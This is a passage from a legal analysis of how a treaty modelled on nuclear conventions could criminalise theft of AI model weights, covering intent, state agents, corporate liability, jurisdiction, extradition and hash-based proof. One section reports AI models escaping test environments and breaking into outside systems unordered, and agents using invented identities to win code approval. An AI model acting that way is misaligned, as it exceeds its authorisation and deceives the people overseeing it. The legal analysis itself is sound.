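> 3. Knowing that unidentified users might misuse a model is not enough for an offence under paragraph 1(c).

### Proving intent from a model's logs

A company that offers a model as a service may log what users ask and what the model answers. These logs can be unusually good evidence of intent, because a suspect may tell a model things they would never write to another person, and the times of the requests can show whether the suspect was planning something before buying equipment.

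But prompts are often ambiguous. In 2025 US prosecutors cited ChatGPT conversations in their case against a man they accused of starting a fire that grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. He had asked whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Prosecutors saw this as an attempt to create an innocent explanation, but someone who feared they had caused a fire by accident might ask the same thing.

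Questions about disease are at least as easy to misread. A novelist, a student and a terrorist might all ask how an outbreak could start. Several people may share one account, and a model can give dangerous information the user never requested. A court should therefore look for a pattern that other evidence supports, such as weeks of increasingly specific questions alongside purchases that match the answers. It should not treat a company's automatic warning about a conversation as proof of the user's intent. Defendants also need access to the whole log, because a passage that looks damning on its own may have come from a story or a safety test.

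In the hypothetical case there may be no log, because the group in State D runs its copy on its own machines and can switch off record-keeping or erase the files. Investigators would have to rely on messages, purchases, witnesses and anything found on seized computers. The laboratory's records in State B could show that the engineer copied the weights, but not that the engineer knew what the group wanted them for. Evidence of that knowledge would have to come from the sale. Some courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. In other courts, an engineer who was careful never to ask might face only the theft and transfer charges.

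## Whether the offences reach state agents, companies and autonomous AI systems

The engineer in the hypothetical case acted alone, but the people most able to steal frontier weights probably work for governments. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* rated deterring other states as most important. Suppression conventions punish individuals, and both nuclear treaties exempt some of what soldiers do. A treaty on weights would be much less useful if it exempted most state hackers.

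The nuclear offences were written for human beings who act intentionally, so they are difficult to apply to companies and to AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

### The military exclusions

Article 4(2) of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, in the text that the Centre for International Law published, excludes two kinds of activity:

- what armed forces do during an armed conflict, where the law of war governs it
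- what a state's military forces do on official duty, to the extent that other international rules govern it.

Article 2(4) of the amended Physical Protection Convention has almost the same wording, as the NPT Briefing Book shows. Both treaties add that the exclusions do not make an unlawful act lawful or prevent prosecution under other laws. State B could therefore still charge a foreign soldier under its own computer-crime law, but other states would have no treaty duty to extradite or prosecute the soldier.

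Article 1(6) of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention defines "military forces" as the armed forces that a state organises, trains and equips mainly for national defence or security, together with people who support those forces and are under their "formal command, control and responsibility".

Most civilian intelligence officers don't meet this definition, so the exclusion would not protect them. In Russia, for example, the GRU is part of the armed forces, while the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, is a civilian agency. If an officer from each copied the same weights in peacetime, only the GRU officer could claim to be exempt.

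A freelance hacker working for a ministry would not be exempt either, unless formally under military command. Governments often use contractors so that they can deny involvement, but to claim the exclusion, a government would have to admit that the hacker was under its military's command.

Even a military hacker might not be exempt in peacetime. No treaty regulates peacetime spying in general, and states disagree about whether copying data from a computer abroad violates another state's sovereignty. A prosecutor could argue that no other international rules govern the theft, so the exclusion does not apply. The defence could reply that general rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, govern everything a military does abroad.

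Some governments have tried to narrow the exclusion through declarations published by the United Nations. Cuba maintains that the convention fully applies when one state's armed forces act against another state outside an armed conflict. Egypt, which has signed but not ratified the convention, accepts Article 4 only if the forces concerned obey international law. Neither declaration settles what the article means for other states.

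| Who copies the weights | Would the nuclear exclusions apply? |
|---|---|
| A civilian intelligence officer | No, unless formally under military command |
| An engineer secretly working for a civilian intelligence service | No |
| A freelance hacker working for a ministry | No, unless formally under military command |
| A military hacker in peacetime | Possibly, if other international rules govern the theft |
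| A military hacker during an armed conflict | Yes, if the law of war governs the operation |

### Weights that armed forces use

Article 2(5) of the amended Physical Protection Convention excludes military nuclear material and any facility containing it. The preamble leaves the protection of such material to the state that possesses it.

This exclusion would be hard to apply to weights because, unlike a kilogram of plutonium, the same model may be in military and civilian use at once. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell to civilians. If a treaty on weights copied Article 2(5), a thief could argue that the treaty did not protect the stolen model because it had a military use.

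If states insist on a military exclusion, it should apply only to particular copies of the model weights, such as those on a defence ministry's own computers. Stealing the laboratory's commercial copy would then remain an offence.

### Official immunity

A state agent whom the exclusions do not cover may still have immunity. Serving presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers are immune from criminal trial in other countries' courts. Accredited diplomats are immune in the country where they serve, which can usually only expel them. Other officials may have immunity for acts they carry out for their state, but the limits of this rule are unsettled.

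Neither nuclear treaty removes the immunities that foreign ministers and others have under customary international law. In the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002, the International Court of Justice held that treaties requiring states to extradite or prosecute suspects do not affect these immunities.

Immunity for official acts has not stopped countries from trying foreign spies. Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's civilian Ministry of State Security, to the United States, where a jury convicted him in 2021 of plotting to steal aviation trade secrets. A civilian intelligence officer who stole model weights could probably be tried too, unless the officer was working under diplomatic cover.

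### What happened when Ukraine sued Russia

The International Court of Justice has considered how a suppression convention applies to state officials. Ukraine sued Russia in January 2017 under the 1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism (the Terrorist Financing Convention), alleging that Russia had failed to prevent and investigate the financing of armed groups in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine also alleged that Russian officials had supplied the missile system that shot down the airliner MH17 in 2014.

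Under the convention, "any person" who finances terrorism commits an offence. Russia argued that this meant only private persons. International law generally treats an official's acts as acts of the state, so Russia thought including officials would amount to holding the state itself responsible for financing terrorism. Ukraine replied that it would be paradoxical if a state had to prevent terrorist financing while its own officials were free to engage in it.

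The International Court of Justice (2019) accepted part of each argument. It held that the convention does not cover a state's own financing of terrorism, because negotiators had considered proposals to include it and had not adopted them. But it also held that the convention's phrase "any person" includes state agents. If an official commits an offence, the state is not automatically responsible under the convention, but it must take appropriate measures against such offences, whoever commits them.

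*Some Steps Forward to Walk a Huge Desert* (2021), a post on the International Law Blog, calls the Court's reasoning on this point dogmatic and finds Russia's argument about attribution logical. The distinction is still useful for criminal law because a court can try an official without first deciding whether the government ordered the crime.

In its final judgment, the International Court of Justice (2024) rejected Ukraine's argument that weapons count as "funds", which the convention defines as "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible". The Court held that the term covers only resources that someone provides or collects for their monetary value. It could include gold, oil or cryptocurrency, but not weapons or training camps. On this reading, giving a terrorist group stolen weights to help it build a weapon would not be terrorist financing, even if the weights were valuable.

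The Court also said that a funder must know, when providing the money, that it will fund terrorism. A court may infer this knowledge if the group receiving the money is notorious for such acts, for example because a UN body has described it as terrorist, but one state's description is not enough on its own. If courts applied the same test to the offence of supplying a model for weapons work, an engineer who sold weights to a UN-listed group would find it hard to claim ignorance. Knowledge would be harder to infer if the buyer were an unknown group.

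### The failure to investigate

Russia lost on only one point under the convention, the Article 9 duty to investigate when a state receives information that someone who has allegedly financed terrorism may be on its territory. In August 2014 Ukraine had sent Russia the names of several suspects, details of their accounts, and descriptions of what the money had bought.

Russia asked for "factual data" in October 2014 without specifying what it needed. It gave no fuller answer until 31 July 2015, almost a year after Ukraine's first message. By then it had cleared two suspects, but said others did not exist in Russia or that it could not find them. The Court held that this was not a meaningful investigation. Ukraine did not need to prove the offences first, and Russia should have worked with Ukraine if it had trouble identifying the suspects.

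The judges found this breach by thirteen votes to two and rejected Ukraine's other claims under the convention by ten votes to five, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024). They found that Russia had not broken its duty to extradite or prosecute, because that duty applies only when there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and Ukraine's information did not provide them.

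Ukraine's lead lawyer, Anton Korynevych, said the judgment had "big value" (The Moscow Times, 2024). But the ruling came more than nine years after Ukraine sent the information, and the Court ordered none of the compensation Ukraine had sought (Brick Court Chambers, *Russia prevails in the ICJ*, 2024).

Suppose State A's intelligence service had recruited the engineer. A treaty modeled on these conventions would not hold State A responsible for the theft, but it would require State A to investigate its own agent once State B sent credible information, such as the engineer's name, the time of the upload and the address of the rented server. State A might only pretend to investigate, and it would be unlikely to extradite its own spy. But State B could then accuse State A of breaking a specific treaty obligation, which is much easier to prove than who ordered a secret operation.

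Drafters should therefore include a separate duty to investigate. Article 10(1) of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention is a good model. Unlike the article that Russia broke, it applies when a state learns that someone has committed an offence on its territory, even if nobody has identified a suspect. This helps in hacking cases, where a victim may know only that the attack came through a computer in a particular country. The amended Physical Protection Convention has no separate duty of this kind.

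Ukraine could bring its case only because neither country had opted out of the Court's jurisdiction under the financing convention. China and India have both opted out under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention. If they did the same under a treaty on weights, no other party could use it to take them to the Court.

Other rules would still largely govern theft by states. The Court noted that Security Council Resolution 1373 separately forbids states to support terrorists. But no comparable rule clearly forbids a state to steal weights for its own use. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give their companies a commercial advantage. That promise was political and did not cover theft for military purposes.

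### Companies that commission a theft

If a rival AI company pays the engineer for the weights, the executives who arranged the deal could be guilty of organising the theft or receiving the file. But if only the executives faced punishment, the company could keep its profits from the stolen model.

The nuclear treaties do not clearly require states to punish companies. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention applies to "any person", but it says "natural or legal person" when describing whom an offender might try to coerce. This suggests that its drafters mentioned companies when they meant to include them. The Convention also gives suspects the right to a visit from a consular official, which makes sense only for human beings.

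Article 5 of the Terrorist Financing Convention requires each party to make a company liable when someone responsible for managing or controlling it commits an offence in that role. Individuals who commit the offence remain liable too. The company's liability may be criminal, civil or administrative, so countries such as Germany, where companies cannot commit crimes, can impose administrative fines instead.

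This rule works for a company whose chief executive commissions a theft, but it may not cover one whose managers tell a junior employee to catch up with a rival and ask no questions when the employee produces a finished model. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention deals better with the second case because it also makes a company liable if poor supervision by a senior person allowed someone under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit.

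A treaty on weights should include both rules. Fines alone may not deter a company that has obtained a frontier model, so courts should also be able to order it to delete the weights and surrender any profits. The same rules would apply to a private firm that hacks for a government, but they would be hard to enforce if that government were responsible for punishing the firm.

### AI agents that break into other systems

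In 2026 two AI companies disclosed break-ins that no human had ordered. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in July that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct human instruction. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests.

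Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement before OpenAI explained what had happened. It also notes that the main US computer-crime statute requires knowing or intentional access but not malice. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a human who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in this way would be committing a crime.

An AI agent can commit the act that makes up an offence without any person having intended it. The agent that entered the system is not a legal person, so no court can try it, and the employees who ran the test may not have intended or expected the break-in. Alston & Bird explains that an agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that nobody authorised.

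Charging the company may not solve the problem. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that under US law a company is criminally guilty only if at least one individual employee had wrongful intent.

A treaty on weights would have the same gap. If an AI agent copied protected weights to an outside server during a test, the theft offence would apply only if prosecutors could prove that a person intended the copying. The offence would cover someone who told an agent to steal the weights, because that person would be using the agent as a tool. But the thief might falsely claim that the agent acted on its own. Prosecutors would then need the agent's instructions and logs to show what the thief had asked it to do.

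### Recklessness, supervision and corporate liability

One answer is to punish recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A manager who ignored warnings that an agent could escape might be guilty, but one who took sensible precautions and did not foresee the failure would not be. After the 2026 disclosures, fewer managers could claim they had never considered the danger.

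Recklessness fits poorly with the nuclear model, however, because the offences in both treaties require intention. Making recklessness a treaty crime could also discourage useful research, because a safety tester who feared extradition might run fewer tests or record less about them. National law is better suited to punishing reckless managers.

A duty to supervise would not require proof of intent. A company would have to isolate agents during risky tests, monitor them, be able to stop them, and warn others quickly if something went wrong. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes a similar point about warnings, citing a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute to argue that organisations need clear procedures for when agents affect outsiders. The case involved attempts to persuade a human to approve code by using invented identities, though the institute reported that none of its agents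 had escaped the test environment.

Ahmed Ghappour, a computer-law scholar at New York Law School, calls the models "the company's tool" and thinks the more interesting questions may concern negligence and product liability rather than criminal hacking law, according to Sumsub (2026). A civil claim could compensate the victim without proof of criminal intent, but it might do little to prevent harm if stolen weights have already spread.

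Corporate liability could enforce the duty to supervise, but the existing treaty rules both depend on a human offender. Article 5 of the Terrorist Financing Convention requires that a manager committed the offence, and Article 12 of the Budapest Convention requires that the company failed to control the person who did. A rule for AI agents would have to make the company liable for its own poor precautions.

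These rules might read as follows. The wording is an illustration and comes from no published draft:

> The offences in this Convention apply to any person, including a person who acts for a State. Each State Party shall ensure that a company established in its territory is liable if (a) a person who manages or controls the company commits an offence in that role; (b) poor supervision by such a person allows someone under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit; or (c) an AI system that the company operates copies protected weights to a place outside their owner's control, and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The company's liability may be criminal, civil or administrative. The duty to extradite or prosecute applies only to individuals.

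Paragraph 2(c) would also apply if an AI agent copied its own developer's weights, because the escaped copy could be as dangerous as a stolen one. The phrase "reasonable steps" would need detailed standards, because without them a court could judge a company's precautions too harshly after an accident.

The offence of receiving stolen weights would also need a small change. The earlier illustrative clause applies to a person who knows that "someone" took the weights without permission. If an AI agent made the copy, a buyer could argue that nobody took them. The clause should instead apply to anyone who knows that the owner had not permitted the copy, whether a person or an AI agent made it.

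## Jurisdiction, extradition and evidence

The engineer in the hypothetical case stole weights in State B, sent them to State C, sold them to a group in State D and now lives in State A. Even well-drafted offences would achieve little unless at least one of these states had jurisdiction, could take custody of the engineer and could obtain enough evidence to convict. The nuclear treaties' rules on jurisdiction and suspects need few changes to cover weights, but their rules on evidence need more because anyone who receives a stolen weight file as evidence also receives a working model.

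### Which states must be able to try a suspect

Both nuclear treaties distinguish between cases in which a state must give its courts jurisdiction and cases in which it may. The table compares Article 9 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention (text from the Centre for International Law), Article 8 of the Physical Protection Convention (text from the NPT Briefing Book) and Article 22 of the UN cybercrime convention (text from the Council of the European Union).

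| Link between the state and the offence | Nuclear Terrorism Convention | Physical Protection Convention | UN cybercrime convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens on the state's territory, or on its ships or aircraft | Must | Must | Must |
| The offender is a national | Must | Must | May |
| The suspect is in the state, which does not extradite | Must | Must | Must if the only reason is that the suspect is a national, otherwise may |
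| The victim is a national | May | Not listed | May |
| The offender is a stateless resident | May | Not listed | May |
| It targets the state itself or its facilities abroad | May | Not listed | May |
| The state is exporting or importing the nuclear material | Not listed | May | Not listed |

None of the three treaties stops a state from claiming wider jurisdiction under its own law.

A treaty on model weights should follow both nuclear treaties, which require states to have jurisdiction over offences their nationals commit abroad, whether or not they have refused extradition. The cybercrime convention lets a state decline that jurisdiction unless it refuses to extradite a suspect solely because the suspect is its national.

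The rule on victims would need a small addition. A laboratory in State B may belong to a company from another country, and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention does not specify whether a "national" includes a company. The new treaty should count companies as nationals and make clear whether the parent company's state may also claim jurisdiction.

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention's exclusion of domestic cases would apply if the engineer and all the victims were nationals of State B, and the engineer copied the weights to a drive there and never left. State B would then have no treaty duty to prosecute. It could still ask other parties for evidence, because Article 3 keeps the rules on prevention, fair treatment and legal assistance in force.

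The Physical Protection Convention has no such general exclusion. Article 14(3) merely lets a state withhold information about its criminal proceedings if the offender and the stolen material both stay in the country. This narrower exemption is the better model for the theft of weights, but a state could rarely be sure it applied, because a copy might be abroad.

### Where a copied file is stolen

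The location of a theft is less clear for model weights than for plutonium, which has to be taken from a particular building. A thief can steal weights from a laboratory in one country while working in a second and sending the file to a third.

Existing law lets more than one state claim jurisdiction over the theft of model weights. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which concerned a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice observed that courts in many countries claim jurisdiction if one element of an offence, and especially its effects, occurs on their territory. On that approach, the states where the laboratory, the thief's keyboard and the server are located could each claim jurisdiction over the copying. Receiving the stolen weights is a separate offence, which takes place where the buyer's machine is located.

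If the engineer had started the upload from a hotel in a fifth country, that country would have jurisdiction too, which is useful because its police might be the first to find the engineer's laptop. But the definition should not include every country through which the data passed. Internet traffic can cross several borders without the sender choosing the route, and the countries along the way may have no evidence and no interest in the case.

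Drafters could settle the point in the treaty. The following wording is an illustration and comes from no published draft:

> An offence takes place in the territory of a State if the person acts there, if the computer that held the weights is there, or if a copy arrives there. It does not take place in a State merely because data passed through that State.

### The hypothetical case under these rules

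The next table shows how that clause and the jurisdiction rules of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention would apply to the engineer if all four states had joined the treaty.

| State | Jurisdiction over the copying | Jurisdiction over the sale | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the engineer lives | Must have it, because the engineer is a national | Must have it, because the engineer is a national and sold the file from there | Investigate, keep the engineer available, then extradite or prosecute |
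| B, where the laboratory is | Must have it, because the original file was there | May have it, because the laboratory is a victim | Help with evidence if another state prosecutes |
| C, where the server is | Must have it, because a copy arrived there | Must have it if the group downloaded the file from that server | Supply the server's records |
| D, where the group is | None, unless the engineer goes there | Must have it, because the group received the file there | Extradite or prosecute any members it finds |

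State B doesn't have to request extradition. It might prefer to keep the theft quiet, or might doubt that its evidence is good enough. State A would have to act anyway once it had reason to suspect the engineer.

The nuclear treaties do not rank competing extradition requests, so if States B and C both ask for the engineer, State A, which is holding him or her, chooses between them or prosecutes the case itself. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention requires a state that detains a suspect to immediately notify the other states with jurisdiction, and to tell them whether it intends to prosecute. Under the cybercrime convention, states investigating the same conduct should also consult one another and consider transferring proceedings to a single country.

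State B usually has the best claim to jurisdiction, because the laboratory's staff, access logs and original weights are there. A treaty could give that state priority by default, but the leading laboratories are concentrated in the United States and China, and other governments may not want to agree in advance that those two countries should try most of the cases. They would more easily accept a duty to consult on who prosecutes, with the location of the evidence as one factor.

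State A could also abuse its position by holding a quick, lenient trial. Many countries will not extradite someone already tried for the same acts, so a weak prosecution might protect the engineer from a serious one. Article 19 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention at least requires State A to report the outcome to the UN Secretary-General, who passes it on to the other parties.

### How extradition would work

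If State B asks for the engineer, State A's officials would first check whether the two countries have an extradition treaty that covers the crime. Older treaties often list the crimes they cover, and few of those lists could include stealing model weights. Both nuclear treaties add their offences to every existing extradition treaty between their parties. If a treaty on model weights did the same, State B would not have to negotiate a new extradition treaty.

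Some extradition treaties also apply only to crimes committed on the requesting state's territory. Where necessary, the nuclear treaties therefore require the requested state to treat the offence as if it had also happened in the requesting state.

If two countries have no extradition treaty, a state that normally requires one may choose to treat the convention as the legal basis for extradition. The United States declined a similar option when it joined the UN convention against organised crime in 2005. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a new convention on model weights would probably not lead either country to extradite suspects to the other.

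Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries. A treaty on weights would help by requiring every party to punish the same acts, but State A must also have passed the law. In the 1999 extradition case of Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, the British House of Lords held that the conduct must have been a crime in Britain when it took place. If State A applied the same rule and made stealing weights a crime only after the engineer's upload, it could refuse extradition.

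The two countries might also classify the same act differently. State B could call it theft of protected weights while State A calls it breach of trust. Under Article 35(3) of the cybercrime convention, the test is whether the conduct is a crime in both countries, whatever each calls it. Drafters should adopt that rule because legal systems disagree about whether copying is theft.

Many extradition treaties let a state refuse to surrender someone accused of a political offence. An engineer who published weights to break a company's hold on AI might claim this exception. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention rules out the exception for the offences it covers, and the 2005 Amendment added the same rule to the Physical Protection Convention.

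A state may still refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request was made to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinions. This protection matters in cases between rival powers. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics argued that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. A government could cite that record when refusing an American request, but it must still submit the case to its own prosecutors.

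**Nationals.** State A might not extradite its own nationals at all. Russia's constitution and Chinese law forbid it, and Germany generally extradites Germans only to other EU countries or international courts. Other states, such as the Netherlands, may surrender a national for trial if the person returns home to serve any sentence. Article 11(2) of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention accepts this arrangement if both states agree to it. Otherwise, the engineer would have to be tried in State A.

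### What prosecuting at home requires

The leading case on the duty to extradite or prosecute is *Belgium v. Senegal*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2012. Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, then fled to Senegal. In 2000, victims accused him before a Senegalese court of crimes including torture. Senegal had joined the UN Convention against Torture, but it had not given its courts jurisdiction over torture by foreigners abroad, so its judges dismissed the case.

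Belgium asked for Habré's extradition in 2005, without success, and sued Senegal in 2009. By then Senegal had changed its law, but no trial had begun. Senegal argued that it needed money for such a large trial and that it had referred the matter to the African Union. The Court rejected both excuses and ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite Habré.

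The Court explained that a state has a duty to submit the case to its prosecutors, even if nobody has requested the suspect's extradition. Extradition is an option, and agreeing to it relieves the state of that duty. If a treaty on model weights were read the same way, State A could not wait for State B to request extradition. The cybercrime convention is weaker here because its duty to prosecute nationals arises only when another state has sought extradition and asks for a prosecution.

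The Court also held that every party to the torture convention has an interest in the others' compliance, so Belgium did not have to show that Senegal had harmed it in particular. A state with no AI laboratory could therefore bring a case against State A for sheltering the engineer, provided that both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

The judgment did not order Senegal to convict anyone. A special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016, 16 years after the victims' complaint, and sentenced him to life in prison. If a case about stolen weights took that long, the trial would do almost nothing to secure the model. A treaty should require State A to have its jurisdiction law in place when it joins, and should set a deadline for opening an investigation.

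### Two cases of state-backed theft

In two American cases, a man suspected of stealing information for a foreign state was caught when he travelled to a country that was willing to arrest him.

Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in April 2018, after he went to Belgium to meet a GE Aviation engineer who was secretly cooperating with the FBI. Belgium extradited him to the United States that October. After his conviction in 2021, a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States freed him in November 2024 in a prisoner exchange in which China released three Americans. He had spent about six years and eight months in custody, a third of his sentence.

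The nuclear treaties would not have prevented that release. They require a state to submit a case to its prosecutors and to make the crime punishable by serious penalties, but they do not stop a government from later pardoning or exchanging a prisoner.

The other case involves the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company. In August 2026 US prosecutors charged 17 people with hacking universities, companies and government agencies, often for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the group broke into about 8,000 professors' email accounts and stole at least 31.5 terabytes of academic data and intellectual property. The company allegedly employed and contracted hackers-for-hire, so the case resembles a theft of model weights by a government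 contractor.

Police in Montenegro arrested one of the 17, Amir Barati, a citizen of Iran and Turkey, on 25 June while he was on holiday in Kotor, according to Greig's *Iranian accused of hacking American universities extradited from Montenegro* (2026). None of the 17 was in US custody on 20 August, according to Help Net Security's *US charges 17 Iranian hackers over 31-terabyte academic data theft* (2026), which considered an arrest unlikely anytime soon even though Barati had already been detained. The High Court in Podgorica approved his extradition to the United States, according to Federalna's *Crna Gora izručila SAD-u muškarca osumnjičenog za hakerske napade* (2026), and Montenegrin police announced on 1 October that they had handed him over. He has not been tried, and no arrest of the other 16 appears to have been made public.

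Secrecy probably contributed to Barati's arrest. The United States publicly charged nine other members of the group in 2018, which gave them eight years' warning not to travel to countries that might arrest them. Prosecutors did not publish the indictment that names Barati until almost two months after his arrest.

Article 7 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention requires a state that learns of an offence to inform without delay the other states that have jurisdiction. If a treaty on weights copied this rule, State B would have to tell State A, whose government might warn the engineer. The treaty should let a state delay the notice, or leave out the suspect's name, while an arrest is still possible.

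Barati is also a Turkish citizen, and Turkey's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens except to the International Criminal Court. If he had spent his holiday in Turkey, an American extradition request would have failed. Under a treaty with the same duty to prosecute as the nuclear treaties, Turkey would have had to submit the case to its own prosecutors.

The charges against Barati also helped. Hacking, wire fraud and identity theft resemble ordinary crimes in many countries, so dual criminality was unlikely to be a serious obstacle. Those charges may not fit an engineer who takes model weights using a valid login, because the engineer has used no stolen password and may have deceived nobody. An extradition request based on the new theft offence would succeed only in countries that had adopted it.

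Montenegrin police put the damage from the data theft at about $3.4 billion, according to the Associated Press. That figure is what American universities spent to obtain and access the stolen material, and Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026) notes that prosecutors did not describe it all as a loss. An extradition request for the engineer should likewise not present the cost of training the model as the laboratory's loss.

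A treaty could increase the number of countries where people suspected of stealing or misusing AI model weights risk arrest. It would do much less about suspects who stay in their home country if its government approves of what they did.

### Getting evidence from other countries

State B's investigators know that someone sent a large file to an address in State C. They need the hosting company's records before the company deletes them or the engineer closes the account.

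Article 14 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention obliges the parties to help one another obtain evidence, but sets out no procedure for electronic records. The UN cybercrime convention has much more detailed rules, though it is not yet in force. The investigation could proceed as follows:

- State B calls a contact point in State C, which must be available at all hours.
- State C orders the hosting company to preserve the records. It must keep them for at least 60 days while State B prepares a formal request.
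- State B asks State C to search the server and disclose the data. State C must respond quickly if the data could easily disappear.
- If the records show that a service provider in State D helped to carry the data, State C must promptly disclose enough information to identify that provider and the route.

That last step could lead investigators to the group. Preservation is also easier to obtain than extradition, because State C normally cannot insist that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A state may reserve a limited right to refuse preservation where the convention does not cover the offence and the state expects to refuse the later request for the data.

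Beyond the convention's own offences, states must also share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison. The engineer's conduct may fall outside the convention's offence of illegal access, but the evidence rules could still cover it if national law set a maximum penalty that high for stealing weights. The Budapest Convention's rules on electronic evidence also extend beyond the offences it lists. Drafters of a treaty on weights could therefore adopt existing procedures.

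Article 40 of the cybercrime convention still lets a state refuse to hand over the data if the act is not a crime under its law, or if it considers that helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. It must consult the requesting state first and give reasons. A government protecting its own spy could easily cite security, and its reasons might reveal very little.

Testimony can be easier to share. The cybercrime convention lets witnesses testify by video, so the laboratory's security staff could explain their access logs to a court in State A without leaving State B. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention allows a prisoner to travel to another country to testify if the prisoner and both governments agree. Under a similar rule for model weights, a member of the group imprisoned in State D could describe the sale at the engineer's trial.

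### The right to withhold security information

Both nuclear treaties let a state withhold information if its national law forbids sharing it, or if disclosure would endanger the state's security or the physical protection of nuclear material. The parties must also protect any information they receive in confidence. Under the amended Physical Protection Convention, they may pass it to anyone else only with the consent of the state that supplied it.

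A plutonium case can usually go ahead under these rules because State B can show that a sample is plutonium without explaining how it builds weapons or guards its stores. In a case about model weights, the most obvious evidence is the secret itself. If State A tries the engineer and asks for the laboratory's original file, State B would have to give a foreign government a copy of a frontier model.

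Police in State C face a similar problem when they search the server. Investigators normally copy a disk and examine the copy to avoid altering the original. Here that would create another working copy of the model, which officials in State C could keep or someone could steal from the evidence store. The police should encrypt the copy, restrict access to it and record everyone who opens it. They should send State B the account records and a way of identifying the file, but not the weights.

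If State B refused to share anything about the model, as the nuclear wording would allow, the engineer might be acquitted for lack of evidence, and State A could fairly say that it had done its duty. The treaty needs a method of proof that State B can accept.

### Proving a match without revealing the model

If the stolen file is an exact copy, investigators can compare its digital fingerprint with the original's. The fingerprint is a short number that a program called a hash function calculates from the file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit number, whatever the size of the file. Two different files are extraordinarily unlikely to have the same fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

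A laboratory could divide a 1-terabyte file into a million pieces of 1 megabyte each and take the fingerprint of every piece:

1,000,000 pieces × 32 bytes = 32,000,000 bytes = 32 megabytes

The laboratory could deposit this 32-megabyte list of fingerprints with the body that keeps the treaty's register of protected models. The deposit would show what the file contained before the theft, so the defence could not claim that the laboratory had made up the evidence afterwards. The list would also help identify partial copies. If the laboratory had stopped the upload at 45%, about 450,000 of the one million fingerprints should match.

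Fingerprints don't work if the thief has changed the file. Changing one parameter gives the piece that contains it a completely different fingerprint, and compressing the whole model changes every piece. Experts would then have to compare the parameters directly, but they could use a small sample of them.

After police seized the suspected copy, the court could choose 100 of the million pieces at random. The laboratory would supply those pieces, and the experts would check them against the registered fingerprints to make sure nobody had substituted others. The sample would reveal only 0.01% of the file, far too little to run the model.

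The experts would next measure the correlation between the sampled parameters and those in the same positions in the seized file. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. For two unrelated sets of *n* independent numbers, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about this size:

1 ÷ √*n*

If two models' parameters were independent, the correlation between 10,000 matched pairs would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.01. A lightly altered copy should have a correlation close to 1 with the original, so even this small sample could separate a copy from an unrelated model. Real parameters are not fully independent, so the experts should also test models they know to be unrelated and report those results to the court.

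The defence would have two good ways to challenge the correlation evidence. A thief can rearrange some parts of a model without changing how it works, so a low correlation might only mean that the experts had compared the wrong positions. More importantly for an innocent defendant, a high correlation does not always prove theft. If the laboratory and the defendant had both started from the same open model, their weights might be similar for that reason alone, and the experts would have to rule this out.

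Comparing the models' answers would not reveal any parameters, but similar answers should not be enough to convict anyone of copying the weights, because the similarity might come from distillation.

The defence must be able to repeat any test the prosecution uses. One solution is to put the samples and the seized file on an offline computer in a secure room where experts from both sides can work. American courts use similar arrangements for confidential source code in civil cases. In criminal cases involving classified information, they can replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. Other countries have different rules on secret evidence, so the treaty should set a minimum standard.

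An illustrative clause, again from no published draft, might read:

> A State Party may prove that a file contains protected weights by a fingerprint that the owner registered before the offence, or by asking independent experts to compare samples. It need not give the complete weights to another State or disclose them in court. The defendant's expert shall have an equal opportunity to examine the samples and repeat the comparison. A State Party that seizes protected weights as evidence shall make no more copies than the proceedings require and keep every copy secure.

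Prosecutors may never find a copy to test, because the group in State D can encrypt its file or hide the drive. The case against the engineer could still succeed on records alone. If the laboratory's access and network logs show the engineer opening the weights and 1 terabyte leaving, and the hosting company's records show the same amount arriving in an account the engineer paid for, an innocent explanation is hard to believe. These records would not prove what the group received, so its members might go free unless a witness or their own messages linked them to the file.

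## The duty to protect weights and to help recover them

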